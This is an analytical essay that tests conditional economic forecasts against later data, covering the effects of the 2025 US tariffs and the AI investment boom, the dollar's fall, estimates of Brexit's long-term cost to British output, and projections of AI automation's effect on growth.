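Ferrante and colleagues use a New Keynesian model, in which prices adjust slowly, so a fall in spending can reduce output. The model has separate tariffs for different kinds of goods. It also includes inventories, which matter because firms can import ahead of a tariff and draw on the stock afterwards. It represents the AI boom as a series of shocks to investment. The model matched the actual paths of imports, output and inflation, although Ferrante and colleagues had not targeted any of these when setting it up.

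They used the model to estimate what the tariffs would have done without the boom. Imports would have fallen by 10%, and economic activity would have contracted by 0.7%. In models of this type, such figures normally measure the distance from a trend, so the second probably means that output would have been 0.7% lower than otherwise, and that an economy on course to grow by 2% would still have grown.

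The tariffs' effects also depended on which goods were taxed. A tariff on consumer goods or materials raises prices and costs while lowering output. A tariff on machinery discourages investment, which lowers demand and so puts less upward pressure on prices. The 2025 tariffs fell mainly on consumer goods and largely spared capital goods. In Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's data, the average tariff in December 2025 was 28.1% on clothing, textiles and footwear but 7.5% on machinery and electronics, and computers and telecommunications equipment largely entered duty-free. Ferrante and colleagues conclude that the focus on consumer goods limited the damage to output and made inflation worse.

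The model matched three series it was not fitted to, which is real evidence in its favour. The evidence is not overwhelming, because investment is part of output and brings in imports, which gives a model that includes the investment boom a considerable advantage.

The apparent effect on trade also depends on which dates are compared. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's model doesn't include the AI boom, yet its prediction that trade would fall by 1.2 to 1.4% of GDP, from about 17%, was close to the 1.1% fall between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025. Imports for the whole of 2025 look stronger partly because firms stockpiled early in the year, before most of the tariffs took effect.

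### What the boom can and cannot excuse

An unrelated boom can make a correct conditional forecast look wrong. Suppose the economists in the Wall Street Journal survey cut their growth forecast from 2% to 0.8% entirely because of tariffs, which implies an effect of −1.2 points. If the true effect was −0.7 points, as Ferrante and colleagues' result suggests, growth without the tariffs would have been 2.7%. A forecaster who knew the true effect but shared the economists' 2% baseline would have predicted 1.3%, which is 0.7 points too low. The economists missed by another 0.5 points because they overstated the tariff effect, and smaller tariffs than announced could easily explain that.

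Anyone whose forecast fails can use this defence. Something favourable happens in most years, and an economist can always name it afterwards and assume that it was just large enough to explain the miss. The defence is worth taking seriously only if evidence other than the miss shows how large the boost was.

Brookings cites a St. Louis Fed estimate that the AI boom made up about 40% of growth in 2025 through August. With growth of 2.1%, that is about 0.8 percentage points, close to the size required. But this share overstates the boost if it includes spending on imported servers, which adds nothing to American GDP. Some of the money and labour would also have been used elsewhere without AI.

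A fall in immigration and a federal government shutdown probably held back US growth in 2025. Brookings estimates net immigration that year at between −10,000 and −295,000, against a 25-year median of 1.2 million, and the shutdown lasted six weeks in the autumn. An economist who adjusts the baseline for AI but not for these events will tend to attribute their effects to the tariffs, and so overestimate the damage the tariffs did.

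The boom also depended partly on trade policy. The government exempted much of the equipment that data centres need, and a full tariff on servers would have made the boom smaller. A forecaster in April could not have counted on that exemption lasting.

### Why the dollar fell

Standard theory predicts that a broad tariff will strengthen the currency of the country that imposes it. When Americans buy fewer foreign goods, they need less foreign currency, so the dollar should rise. The stronger dollar makes imports cheaper again, which undoes part of the tariff, and makes American exports dearer for foreigners. Itskhoki gives the approximate size as

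rise in the real exchange rate ≈ σ ÷ (σ + σ* − 1) × rise in the tariff

The real exchange rate is the exchange rate adjusted for price levels. σ measures how strongly American demand for imports responds to their price, and σ* does the same for foreign demand for American goods. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's estimates are 1.9 for σ and 2.5 for σ*, which make the fraction a little over one half. A rise of 7 points in the average tariff should have raised the dollar by about 3.5 to 4%.

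Instead the dollar began to weaken in late January 2025, as Trump announced his first tariffs, and fell sharply after 2 April. Itskhoki attributes this to a second shock that came with the announcement. Investors had long accepted a lower return on dollar assets because they considered them unusually safe and easy to sell, an advantage economists call a convenience yield. Tariffs that broke with decades of American policy may have led investors to value that safety less.

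Two market movements support this. Interest rates on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4 April while the dollar fell, a combination more typical of emerging economies in trouble. The dollar also fell as financial markets became more volatile, although it normally rises at such times. Share and bond prices soon recovered, but the dollar did not. Itskhoki infers that foreigners kept their American assets but became less willing to bear the currency risk. A European pension fund, for example, can keep its American shares and reduce its currency risk by selling dollars in the futures market.

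Another explanation is that the dollar had already risen steeply between October 2024 and January 2025, perhaps because traders expected a trade war, so its later fall may have been a return to normal. This is less convincing for April, when the tariffs were much larger than most people had expected and should have pushed the dollar up further.

The dollar's fall may also have reflected general expectations about American policy. The pound similarly dropped immediately after the Brexit vote, before any trade barrier had changed. This explanation is close to Itskhoki's, but puts more weight on future growth and institutions and less on the dollar's special role. Interest-rate policy looks less important, since he finds that the main movements were unrelated to news about it. Itskhoki acknowledges that it is still unclear why the dollar stopped acting as a refuge in bad times.

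Whether this counts as a response error depends on why the dollar fell. If the tariffs damaged confidence in the dollar, the models left out one of the tariffs' main effects. If investors were reacting to other policies or to events abroad, the miss is a baseline error, and the dollar might have fallen further without the tariffs.

The error probably also made the growth forecasts too pessimistic. With a foreign demand elasticity of 2.5, a 3.5% stronger dollar would have cut American exports by almost 9%. Forecasters who expected that loss were assuming an appreciation that did not happen. A stronger dollar would also have made foreigners' dollar claims on the United States more valuable. Itskhoki puts these claims, net of Americans' own dollar claims abroad, at 175% of GDP, so a 3.5% appreciation would have transferred about 6% of GDP to foreigners. That one-time transfer is far larger than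 the annual gains and losses in the trade model.

### Delayed, offset or overstated

At the end of 2025, the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel thought that much of the damage was still to come, with more of the effects appearing in 2026. In *Why didn't Trump's tariffs crash the economy in 2025?* (Frankel 2025), he pointed to stockpiled goods and to firms that were absorbing the tariffs in their profit margins while they waited to see whether the tariffs would last. He also mentioned unreliable data, postponed tariffs and the AI boom.

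Frankel was at least partly right about prices, since clothing and other heavily taxed goods became more expensive in 2026. But output kept growing, at an annual rate of 2.5% in the first quarter and 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), and at 4.3% in the third. Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026) cites a running estimate of 2.9% for the fourth. This is strong evidence against a large delayed fall in output, but only for the tariffs that were in force. Tariffs fell after the Supreme Court ruling of February 2026, which may have prevented part of the damage Frankel expected.

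Brookings gives more weight to offsetting forces than to the possibilities that the shocks were overestimated, that economists' models were wrong, or that the damage was delayed. The 2026 data support this explanation. *US economy grew at 2.1% in first quarter* (Revell, 2026) reports that investment in AI and computer equipment led growth along with consumer spending. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the third quarter's faster growth mainly to investment and government spending, while exports fell and imports rose. Tax cuts also helped, and Brookings cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that they would raise disposable income by 0.4 percentage points in the first half of 2026.

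If growth from AI is masking tariff damage elsewhere in the economy, industries that handle ordinary consumer goods should be weak. In the second quarter of 2026, output fell in retail trade, in transport and warehousing, and in factories making nondurable goods such as clothing and food. These declines fit that explanation, but an energy shock from a crisis in the Middle East was also raising transport costs, and a single quarter is weak evidence.

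Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, and Stephen Moore, a conservative economist who has advised Trump, say that economists overstated the harm. They have a good case against the recession forecasts, because growth of 2% in 2025 and faster growth in 2026 are hard to reconcile with a large contraction caused by tariffs, even after allowing for AI's contribution to growth. Their case is weaker against trade economists, whose models had long implied small net losses, or even gains, from tariffs that trading partners do not match.

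Although the tariffs did little damage, monthly data up to May 2026 showed no revival in manufacturing employment, which was one of their main aims. The goods trade deficit was also 2.2% larger in 2025 than in 2024.

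## The long-term Brexit forecasts after ten years

Britain avoided the recession that the Treasury forecast for 2016, but most economists had warned mainly of a loss that would build up over many years. Before the referendum, they forecast on average that leaving the EU would, in the long term, make the economy about 4% smaller than it would otherwise have been. The most detailed later study estimates the loss at 6 to 8% by the end of 2025. Its critics object mainly to the countries it compares Britain with. Forecasters also expected lower trade to cause most of the damage, but trade seems to have fallen by less than they assumed.

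### From trade barriers to lost output

Forecasters used gravity models to compare trade between EU members with trade between countries that have an ordinary free trade agreement. Suppose EU members trade 70% more with one another than similar countries without any agreement, and countries with a free trade agreement trade 20% more. Moving from membership to a free trade agreement would then cut trade with the EU from 1.7 to 1.2 times the level without any agreement, or by 29%. If the EU accounts for half of a country's trade and nothing replaces the loss, total trade falls by about 15%.

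Since November 2016, Britain's fiscal forecaster, the OBR, has assumed that exports and imports will both be 15% lower in the long run than if Britain had stayed in the EU. It chose that number to match the average of several outside studies (OBR, 2025).

Forecasters also have to estimate how much output falls when trade falls. The trade models described earlier imply a fairly small loss. If imports make up 30% of a country's spending and fall by 15%, the share spent on domestic goods rises from 70% to 74.5%. With a trade elasticity of 5, welfare falls by 1.2%, or by about 2.5% if half of production costs go on intermediate goods. Forecasts of larger losses add an effect on productivity, because firms that face less foreign competition have less reason to improve, and a country that trades less specializes less in what it does best.

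The OBR assumes that productivity will be 4% lower. It based this figure on outside estimates of what would happen if Britain left with a typical free trade agreement, rather than calculating it from the 15% fall in trade. The estimated losses ranged from 1.8% to 10% and averaged about 4%. With a 15% fall in trade, the lowest estimate implies that each 1% of lost trade lowers output by 0.12%, and the highest implies 0.67%. Estimates of lost trade also differed between the studies, but the treatment of productivity mattered more. In 2017, Swati Dhingra and colleagues published estimates from two methods. Their trade model, which held productivity fixed, gave losses of roughly 1 to 3%, while a calculation based on past evidence of how trade affects incomes gave 6 to 9%.

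The Treasury's April 2016 estimate of 6.2% also included a large productivity effect. In *The effect of trade intensity on productivity* (2018), however, the OBR declined to build a link from trade to productivity into its five-year forecasts, partly because any effect might take longer than that to appear. It adopted the 4% assumption two years later. The OBR's *How are our Brexit trade forecast assumptions performing* gives 15 years as the time needed for the full effect.

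### Two estimates of the loss

Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, compared Britain with 33 other countries: the 27 EU members, the United States, Canada, Japan, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. They saw no single best way to weight these countries, so they used five. One weighted them equally, and three weighted them by GDP, by GDP divided by distance from Britain, and by trade with Britain. The fifth was a synthetic control, which chose weights to match Britain as closely as possible over the ten years before the referendum.

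British GDP per head rose by 4% between the referendum and the year to early 2025. It grew by 6 to 10% less than in the comparison countries, depending on how those countries were weighted, and the five estimates averaged 8%. The shortfall was smallest when the countries were weighted by GDP and distance, and largest with the synthetic control and the equally weighted average.

They also compared British firms with one another. Their survey, the Decision Maker Panel, had asked about 7,000 firms how much they depended on the EU just before the vote. Bloom and colleagues combined EU exports, EU imports, EU workers, EU regulation, EU directors and EU ownership into a measure of exposure from 0 to 1. They then estimated the equation

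growth of a firm in a year = β × exposure × (1 after the vote, 0 before) + firm effect + year effect + other influences

The firm effect removes each firm's usual growth rate, and the year effect removes whatever affected all firms that year. The researchers also controlled for how badly each firm said the pandemic had hit it. This hardly changed the results, because the firms most exposed to the EU were not the ones hit hardest by Covid.

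The average firm had an exposure of 0.1. After the vote, its investment grew 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly than that of a firm with no exposure, which adds up to 12% over seven years. Employment and total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, each grew about 0.5 points a year more slowly. Together these effects imply that GDP was 6% lower by 2023–24.

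| Estimated effect of Brexit | Countries compared, 2025 version | Firms compared, 2025 version | Both methods, 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −8% | −6% | −6 to −8% |
| Business investment | −18% | −12% | −12 to −13% |
| Employment | −4% | −3% | −3 to −4% |
| Productivity | −4% | about −3.5% in private firms | −3 to −4% |

In their 2026 revision, Bloom and colleagues extended the estimates to the end of 2025, and only the range for investment changed. The two methods' original estimates had differed most for investment, at 12% and 18%, but most of that gap has now closed.

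Bloom and colleagues compared their results with forecasts that the IMF had collected in 2016, whose average was a long-run loss of about 4%. They estimated that the actual loss was 4 to 6% in 2021, five years after the vote, and 6 to 8% in 2025. Bloom, Bunn and colleagues write in *Brexit’s slow‑burn hit to the UK economy* that forecasters had assumed most of the damage would arrive within five years. On this evidence, the average forecast was about right for 2021 but too small for 2025.

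They say this is because leaving took much longer than expected. Just under 40% of firms named Brexit as one of their three main sources of uncertainty after the vote. That share rose to about 55% in early 2019, when Parliament repeatedly rejected the withdrawal agreement, and stayed below 40% only from the second quarter of 2021, after the new trade deal had taken effect. The early forecasts had mostly left out the cost of such uncertainty.

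### Whether Britain could have kept up with the United States

In *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, the economist Julian Jessop argues that the 8% estimate is far too high. Jessop points out that the British economy grew by about 12% after 2016, more than those of Germany, France, Italy and Japan. With another 8%, it would have outgrown every G7 country except the United States, and Jessop considers that possible but unlikely.

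Population growth accounts for nearly 8 points of that 12%, so the comparison makes Britain's growth look stronger than it was. Bloom said Britain had been growing fast before the vote and could have at least partly kept up with the United States, according to Hiru News' *Brexit cost 6% of UK economy, Bank of England data suggests*, a reprint of a BBC report.

Jessop's objection to the synthetic control is harder to answer. The United States has a weight of 61.4%, followed by Estonia with 10.9%, Greece with 9.5% and Italy with 6.7%. Ireland, Latvia, Iceland and Hungary make up the rest, and Germany and France have no weight. Jessop argues that the American economy grew unusually fast because of cheap energy, a large fiscal stimulus and the AI boom, none of which Britain would have shared by staying in the EU.

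If such advantages added 5 points to American growth, they would add about 3 points to the loss estimated by synthetic control. Synthetic control is one of the five methods, so removing those 3 points would lower the average of 8% by just 0.6 points. The GDP-weighted estimate would fall too, because the American economy is so large.

The United States makes up only one thirty-third of the equally weighted average, which still produces one of the largest losses, so American growth cannot explain the whole gap. However, this average gives Malta the same weight as Germany, and it includes many eastern European countries that were still catching up with richer ones. Those countries may be no better a guide to Britain than the United States is.

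Jessop prefers France and Germany as comparators. Since 2016 British GDP per head has grown slightly less than French and slightly more than German, which would imply that Brexit cost Britain almost nothing. France and Germany resemble Britain in size and location, but Germany had problems of its own, including the loss of Russian gas. Brexit probably hurt both countries a little too, which would make Britain's loss look smaller than it was. The weighting by GDP and distance, which favours large, nearby economies, still gives a loss of 6%, though the United States may have a noticeable weight in that calculation too.

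Bloom and colleagues tested their synthetic control by applying it to every other country as if that country had held the referendum. Britain was at the bottom of the range for GDP and investment. If the order were random, any given country would come last among 34 about 3% of the time. This is decent evidence that something unusual happened to Britain, but it only partly answers Jessop's objection, because a country whose control is 61% American will show a large shortfall whenever the United States does unusually well.

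The comparison of firms answers the objection more directly because it uses no other countries, but it also has weaknesses. Firms more exposed to the EU grew faster than others before 2016, and they might have lost some of that lead anyway. These firms also showed no significant slowdown in sales or output per worker, although their TFP growth fell. Bloom and colleagues suggest that Brexit raised prices, which would hide a fall in the volume of sales.

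The method also assumes that Brexit did not affect firms with no EU exposure, about a fifth of the sample (the "missing intercept" problem). Weaker demand and general uncertainty probably hurt those firms too, which would make the 6% too low, but lower interest rates and easier hiring probably helped them, which would make it too high.

Easier hiring is especially important for the employment estimate, which Jessop calls implausible. Unemployment has averaged little more than 4% since 2016, so filling another 3 to 4% of jobs would have required hiring many people who were not looking for work. Extra migrants could in principle have filled those jobs. But *The costs of separation* (Springford and Spisak, 2026) cites estimates that Brexit and the later migration rules increased the number of foreign-born workers by about 207,000, because arrivals from outside the EU more than replaced the missing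 EU workers.

A more likely explanation is that exposed firms hired fewer people and other firms hired some of the people they would have hired. Comparing the two groups would then exaggerate the fall in total employment. When Bloom and colleagues ran their test on other countries, Britain's shortfall in employment also stood out less than its shortfall in GDP.

If labour earns about two-thirds of national income, a 3% fall in employment accounts for roughly 2 percentage points of the 6% loss. Without that fall, the estimate would be about 4%, the same as the average forecast. A loss of 4 to 6% therefore seems easier to defend than one of 8%.

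Revised official statistics may narrow the gap a little further. In September 2026 Britain's statistics office raised its estimate of GDP growth since 1997 by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). If the revision is spread evenly over those years, it would add about 1 percentage point to Britain's total growth since the referendum. Other countries revise their figures too, so the gap could narrow by less than that.

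### Whether trade fell by 15%

The trade forecasts need a separate check even if the estimated loss of output is right. In *The cost of Brexit, ten years on*, a Centre for European Reform study, Springford and Spisak (2026) used a gravity model to estimate how much trade the new barriers had prevented.

| Trade with the EU | British exports | British imports |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | −16% | −14% |
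| Services | −7% | −19% |
| Total | −12% | −16% |
| Effect on trade with the whole world | −5% | −8% |

Trade with the EU fell by about 15%, but total trade fell by less than half as much, because the EU accounts for only about half of Britain's trade and trade with other countries changed by less than 1%. The OBR describes its 15% figure as the average of studies of trade between Britain and the EU, yet applies it to all exports and imports. If trade with other countries hadn't changed, trade with the EU would have had to fall by about 30% for total trade to fall by 15%.

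Even these estimates may be too large. Most earlier studies compared Britain's trade with the EU to its trade with the rest of the world, and the two had moved broadly together. Springford and Spisak also use trade among 12 EU members as a benchmark. That trade grew strongly between 2022 and 2024, and they assume that Britain would have shared in the growth if it had stayed in the EU. The assumption is reasonable for a country so closely tied to its neighbours, but Britain might not have shared in all of the growth.

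Studies using a different method, synthetic control, give a similar total. They find that Britain's total goods trade was 10 to 15% lower than it would have been without Brexit, with no significant effect on services. If goods are about half of trade, the overall loss is 5 to 7%.

Jessop thinks the loss is even smaller. He notes that Britain's trade intensity (trade relative to GDP) has continued to track that of its EU peers, with strong services making up for weak goods. He concludes that Brexit reduced trade intensity by a few per cent at most. Springford and Spisak reply that services were growing quickly worldwide, so British services trade could do well and still fall short of what it would have been inside the single market.

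The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has defended its assumption that Brexit will make UK trade 15% lower in the long run than it would have been inside the EU. In March 2022 it found little in the data to contradict 15% as a reasonable central estimate, and found that Britain had missed much of the recovery in world trade after the pandemic. In March 2024 it judged the assumption "broadly on track", but noted a wide gap between trade in goods and trade in services.

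Part of the disagreement comes from what each figure measures. Springford and Spisak isolate the effect of trade barriers, but a smaller economy also trades less, even if trade intensity stays the same. If barriers cut trade by 6.5% and GDP is 6% lower, total trade is about 12% lower, which is much closer to 15%. But trade lost because the economy is smaller cannot also explain why it became smaller, so 6.5% is the better figure for the link from trade to productivity.

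At the OBR's ratio of 4% less productivity for 15% less trade, a 6.5% fall in trade implies a productivity loss of only about 1.7%. The trade loss may still grow, since the full terms of the deal took effect in stages. But trade with the EU dropped sharply as soon as the new rules began in January 2021, so it seems unlikely that more than half of the loss is still to come.

The OBR's October 2026 outlook still lists post-Brexit trade barriers among the shocks that have weakened the economy and leaves its forecast for medium-term TFP growth unchanged from March. In late November, EconoTimes' *UK-EU Talks Target Trade Frictions as Brexit’s Economic Effects Persist* (2026) still reported 4% as the OBR's estimate.

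New trade deals elsewhere have done little to fill the gap. The government expected its agreement with Australia to raise GDP by 0.1% over 15 years. It gave the same figure for its deal with Japan, which largely copied one Britain would have had as an EU member.

### The right size for partly different reasons

The timing of the damage makes it hard to credit the trade models. Britain kept its old access to the EU market until the end of 2020, and Brexit did not significantly reduce trade with the EU before then. Yet Bloom and colleagues estimated that GDP was 4 to 6% lower in 2021 because of Brexit. A forecast of a 4% loss from trade barriers was close to the outcome that year mainly because something else had already caused a loss of similar size.

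Bloom and colleagues found that uncertainty explained most of the weakness in investment. Uncertainty was also more closely associated with the productivity slowdown than lower expected sales were. Between 2017 and 2020, nearly 10% of finance directors spent at least six hours a week preparing for Brexit, and another quarter spent one to five hours. The largest effects on total factor productivity came between 2018 and 2020, before the trade deal.

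The BBC reported that, in the revised study, about half of the total loss came from the surprise and uncertainty after the vote and the rest from trade barriers after 2021. Trade barriers would then account for a loss of 3 to 4%, out of a total of 6 to 8%, and the early forecasts would have been nearly right about trade and wrong only to leave out uncertainty. But the measured fall in trade implies a smaller trade effect of around 2%, unless productivity is more sensitive to trade than the OBR assumes. The two causes are also hard to separate, because a firm's decision not to build a factory in 2018 still reduces output in 2025.

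The OBR's 4% estimate combines the effects of trade barriers and uncertainty in a questionable way. It comes from studies of a permanent trade agreement, but the OBR says that about two-fifths of the loss, or 1.6%, occurred before the agreement took effect, because uncertainty had held back investment. If the trade barriers alone will eventually reduce productivity by 4%, the loss from uncertainty should be added to that, for a total of 5.6%. In *The effect on productivity of leaving the EU*, from March 2020, the OBR expected that some of the early damage might fade once firms knew the new trading rules, which would bring the total back towards 4%.

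Failing to foresee the drawn-out exit was partly a condition error, because forecasters assumed a quicker move to the new arrangements. Some models also left out the uncertainty, which was a response error. The Treasury's short-term forecast included uncertainty but put the damage too early. Bloom and colleagues' estimates suggest that the 3.6% loss in the Treasury's milder scenario occurred, but nearer 2021 than mid-2018.

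Forecasters were also wrong about migration. Most economists expected trade, investment and migration all to be lower outside the EU, according to Springford's *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Federal Trust, 2025). In 2020 the OBR assumed that net migration would settle at 129,000 a year and that the new migration rules would reduce output. By March 2025 it had raised the figure to 340,000. The extra workers raised total GDP, which hid some of the damage from Brexit, but they had much less effect on GDP per head.

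The long-term forecasts were useful to a voter in 2016 who wanted to know whether leaving would make the country poorer. They got the direction right and the size roughly right. The Treasury's forecast of a 6.2% loss is within the range that Bloom and colleagues now estimate, though many people dismissed it after the predicted recession failed to appear. The match is weaker evidence that the models are reliable, because a country that left a trading bloc quickly and on clear terms might lose much less than Britain did, even if the same gravity model predicted the same loss for both.

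How much a government can recover also depends on what caused the loss. Members of a customs union charge no tariffs on one another and share a common tariff on outsiders. According to Springford and Spisak, joining one would reverse only about a quarter of the loss in goods exports to the EU and 7% of the loss in goods imports. Most of the trade loss came from leaving the single market, whose members avoid repeated checks by sharing product rules. Rejoining the single market would restore more trade, but it would not recover what was lost while firms put off investment.

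## Projections of what AI automation will do to output

Economists' projections of what AI will add to output over ten years range from less than 1% to several times today's GDP. The low projections multiply the share of work that AI affects by the cost savings on that work. The high ones come from growth models in which machines replace most workers or take over research. Both are conditional forecasts. By late 2026 AI had improved faster than the low projections assumed, but official statistics showed at most a small effect on output.

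### Four numbers multiplied together

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in 2024. About 20% of American work, weighted by its value, consisted of tasks that a language model could affect. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of these within ten years. Experiments with writing and customer service had found average labour savings of 27%. Labour is a little over half of costs, so total costs in the affected tasks would fall by about 14.4%. By Hulten's theorem, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the product:

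0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

TFP would be 0.66% higher after ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

The 23% is the weakest of these numbers because it comes from a study of computer vision, which covers work such as inspecting goods by eye, while most of the exposed tasks involve reading and writing. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on an online forum, objects more broadly that the paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the channels that could matter most. Faster scientific research is an obvious candidate.

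Other economists got much larger results from the same kind of multiplication. The table shows how quickly the answer grows as the inputs change.

| Work exposed | Share worth automating | Cost saving | TFP after ten years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14.4% | +0.7% | 0.07 |
| 20% | 80% | 14.4% | +2.3% | 0.2 |
| 40% | 80% | 14.4% | +4.6% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 80% | 28.8% | +9.2% | 0.9 |

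The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth, according to the literature review in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The last two rows of the table fall within that range. The first and last rows differ by a factor of 14, though both apply the same theorem to the same economy.

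Published figures differ partly because they measure different things. In 2024 economists at the OECD estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (TFP). In 2025 the OECD published a range of 0.4 to 1.3 points for labour productivity in the most exposed countries. When TFP rises, firms also invest more, so in standard models labour productivity eventually rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a share of 57%, the first range becomes 0.4 to 1.1 points, close to the second. Goldman Sachs's much-quoted 2023 figure of 1.5 points a year was also for labour productivity.

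Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities. According to Karger and colleagues, it projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

More recent estimates vary just as widely. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which needs a growth projection to estimate emissions, lists one model in which AI adds 1.4 or 1.7 percentage points a year to global growth. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats Acemoglu's calculation using its own experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, which found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time needed for a task by another 8%. It projects this forward and multiplies a 19.9% share of tasks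 by a 175.1% productivity gain and a 57% labour share, which gives a gain of about 20% over ten years, 30 times Acemoglu's figure.

Most of that increase comes from the larger gain per task, but a factor of more than four comes from dropping the 23%, which amounts to assuming that firms will automate every exposed task. The new calculation also multiplies by a productivity gain where Acemoglu used a cost saving, and the two differ greatly when changes are large. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 64% less time for the same task. If the economy uses tasks in fixed proportions, the total gain is then about 8%. If spending on each task stays constant, it is 12%. The full 20% requires an elasticity of substitution of 2, which means that buyers shift strongly towards whatever AI makes cheaper.

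### Why bottlenecks limit the gain

The production function from the German gas debate can also show what happens when an input becomes abundant. Let G be the output of the tasks that AI takes over and X the output of the rest, with α as the automated tasks' share of spending beforehand. If the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1, total output has a ceiling however large G becomes:

highest possible output = (1 − α)^(−σ/(1 − σ)) times the old level

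The table gives the ceiling for two elasticities. At an elasticity of 1 there is no ceiling, so the last column shows the result of a tenfold increase in G.

| Share of spending automated | σ = 0.25, unlimited AI output | σ = 0.5, unlimited AI output | σ = 1, ten times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.08 times | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3.2 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 7.9 times |
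| 99% | 4.6 times | 100 times | 9.8 times |

Economists call the remaining human tasks weak links. If AI drafts a thousand contracts an hour but a lawyer still has to read each one, the lawyer's time limits how many contracts the firm can complete. The lower rows show why automating the last few tasks can matter more than automating the first half.

If AI took over tasks that make up 90% of spending within 25 years, even unlimited output from those tasks would add a limited amount to annual growth: about 3 percentage points if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.25, and almost 10 if it is 0.5. This assumes that the amount of work people do in the remaining tasks stays the same. If workers displaced by AI move into those tasks, the ceiling on output could rise by up to a quarter when AI automates 20% of tasks by spending, and up to tenfold when it automates 90%. How easily people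 can change jobs may therefore matter as much as the elasticity.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes recent growth models of AI automation. In a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI can automate both production and research, but tasks are hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution below 1), so slowly improving human labour holds back growth. Tom Davidson and colleagues find that runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. These results are compatible because bottlenecks limit growth only while some tasks remain unautomated.

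### How growth could become explosive

In ordinary growth models, adding machines to a fixed workforce brings ever smaller gains. A machine that can do everything a worker does removes this limit, because its owners can expand the workforce as well as the equipment. Suppose such a machine costs $100,000 to build and earns $60,000 a year after upkeep. If owners reinvest half of the earnings in more machines, the number of machines and their output both grow by 30% a year. This assumes that earnings per machine do not fall as the number of machines rises, but they would fall if land, energy or minerals ran short.

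GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, has a similar loop. Investors buy computing power, which lets AI perform more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. In a 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. Wages can keep rising while people still do tasks that machines cannot, but may collapse once few such tasks are left. In another of Korinek's models, which Karger and colleagues cite, output grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

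Research can create a second loop, which economists often write as

growth of technology = c × (research effort)^λ × (technology)^(−β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If AI does the research and better technology supplies proportionally more of it, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ − β) each time technology doubles. With λ at 0.5, growth is 15% faster after each doubling if β is 0.3, and 13% slower if β is 0.7. In the first case, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinite technology at a finite date. Something the formula leaves out would have to prevent that, but growth could become very fast first.

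A small change in either exponent can therefore change the projection from slowing growth to explosive growth, and no one has measured the exponents precisely for an economy in which AI does the research. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2024 and put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%, assuming someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They thought regulation, physical limits or problems controlling AI might prevent such growth.

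### What economists expect if AI improves quickly

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the American economy in three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 leading economists, 52 specialists in AI and AI policy, 38 forecasters with very accurate records and 401 members of the public.

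In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. The scenarios include an ability only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, but firms may still be slow to use it.

On average, economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61%. Yet the median forecast in every group, allowing for all three scenarios, was annual GDP growth of 2.5%, only half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecasts. For the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5%. If growth stayed one percentage point higher for 20 years, the economy would end up about a fifth larger than it otherwise would.

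The economists also expected that in the rapid scenario the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The survey report attributes roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. It notes that shifts of this size have precedents, including growth after the Second World War.

This survey separates beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy, which most AI forecasts mix together. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. In the terms used for tariffs, the experts disagree more about the response than about the condition. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore resolve less of their disagreement than one might expect.

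The gap between 3.5% growth and explosive growth also comes partly from different assumptions. In the survey's rapid scenario, robots can assist in any home or factory but do not replace every worker. The models that produce 18% or 30% growth assume that machines can do nearly all work and that firms use them to do it.

### How far AI had moved by late 2026

The experiments behind Acemoglu's estimate of cost savings used early language models, and AI has improved a great deal since then. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks AI models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes people.

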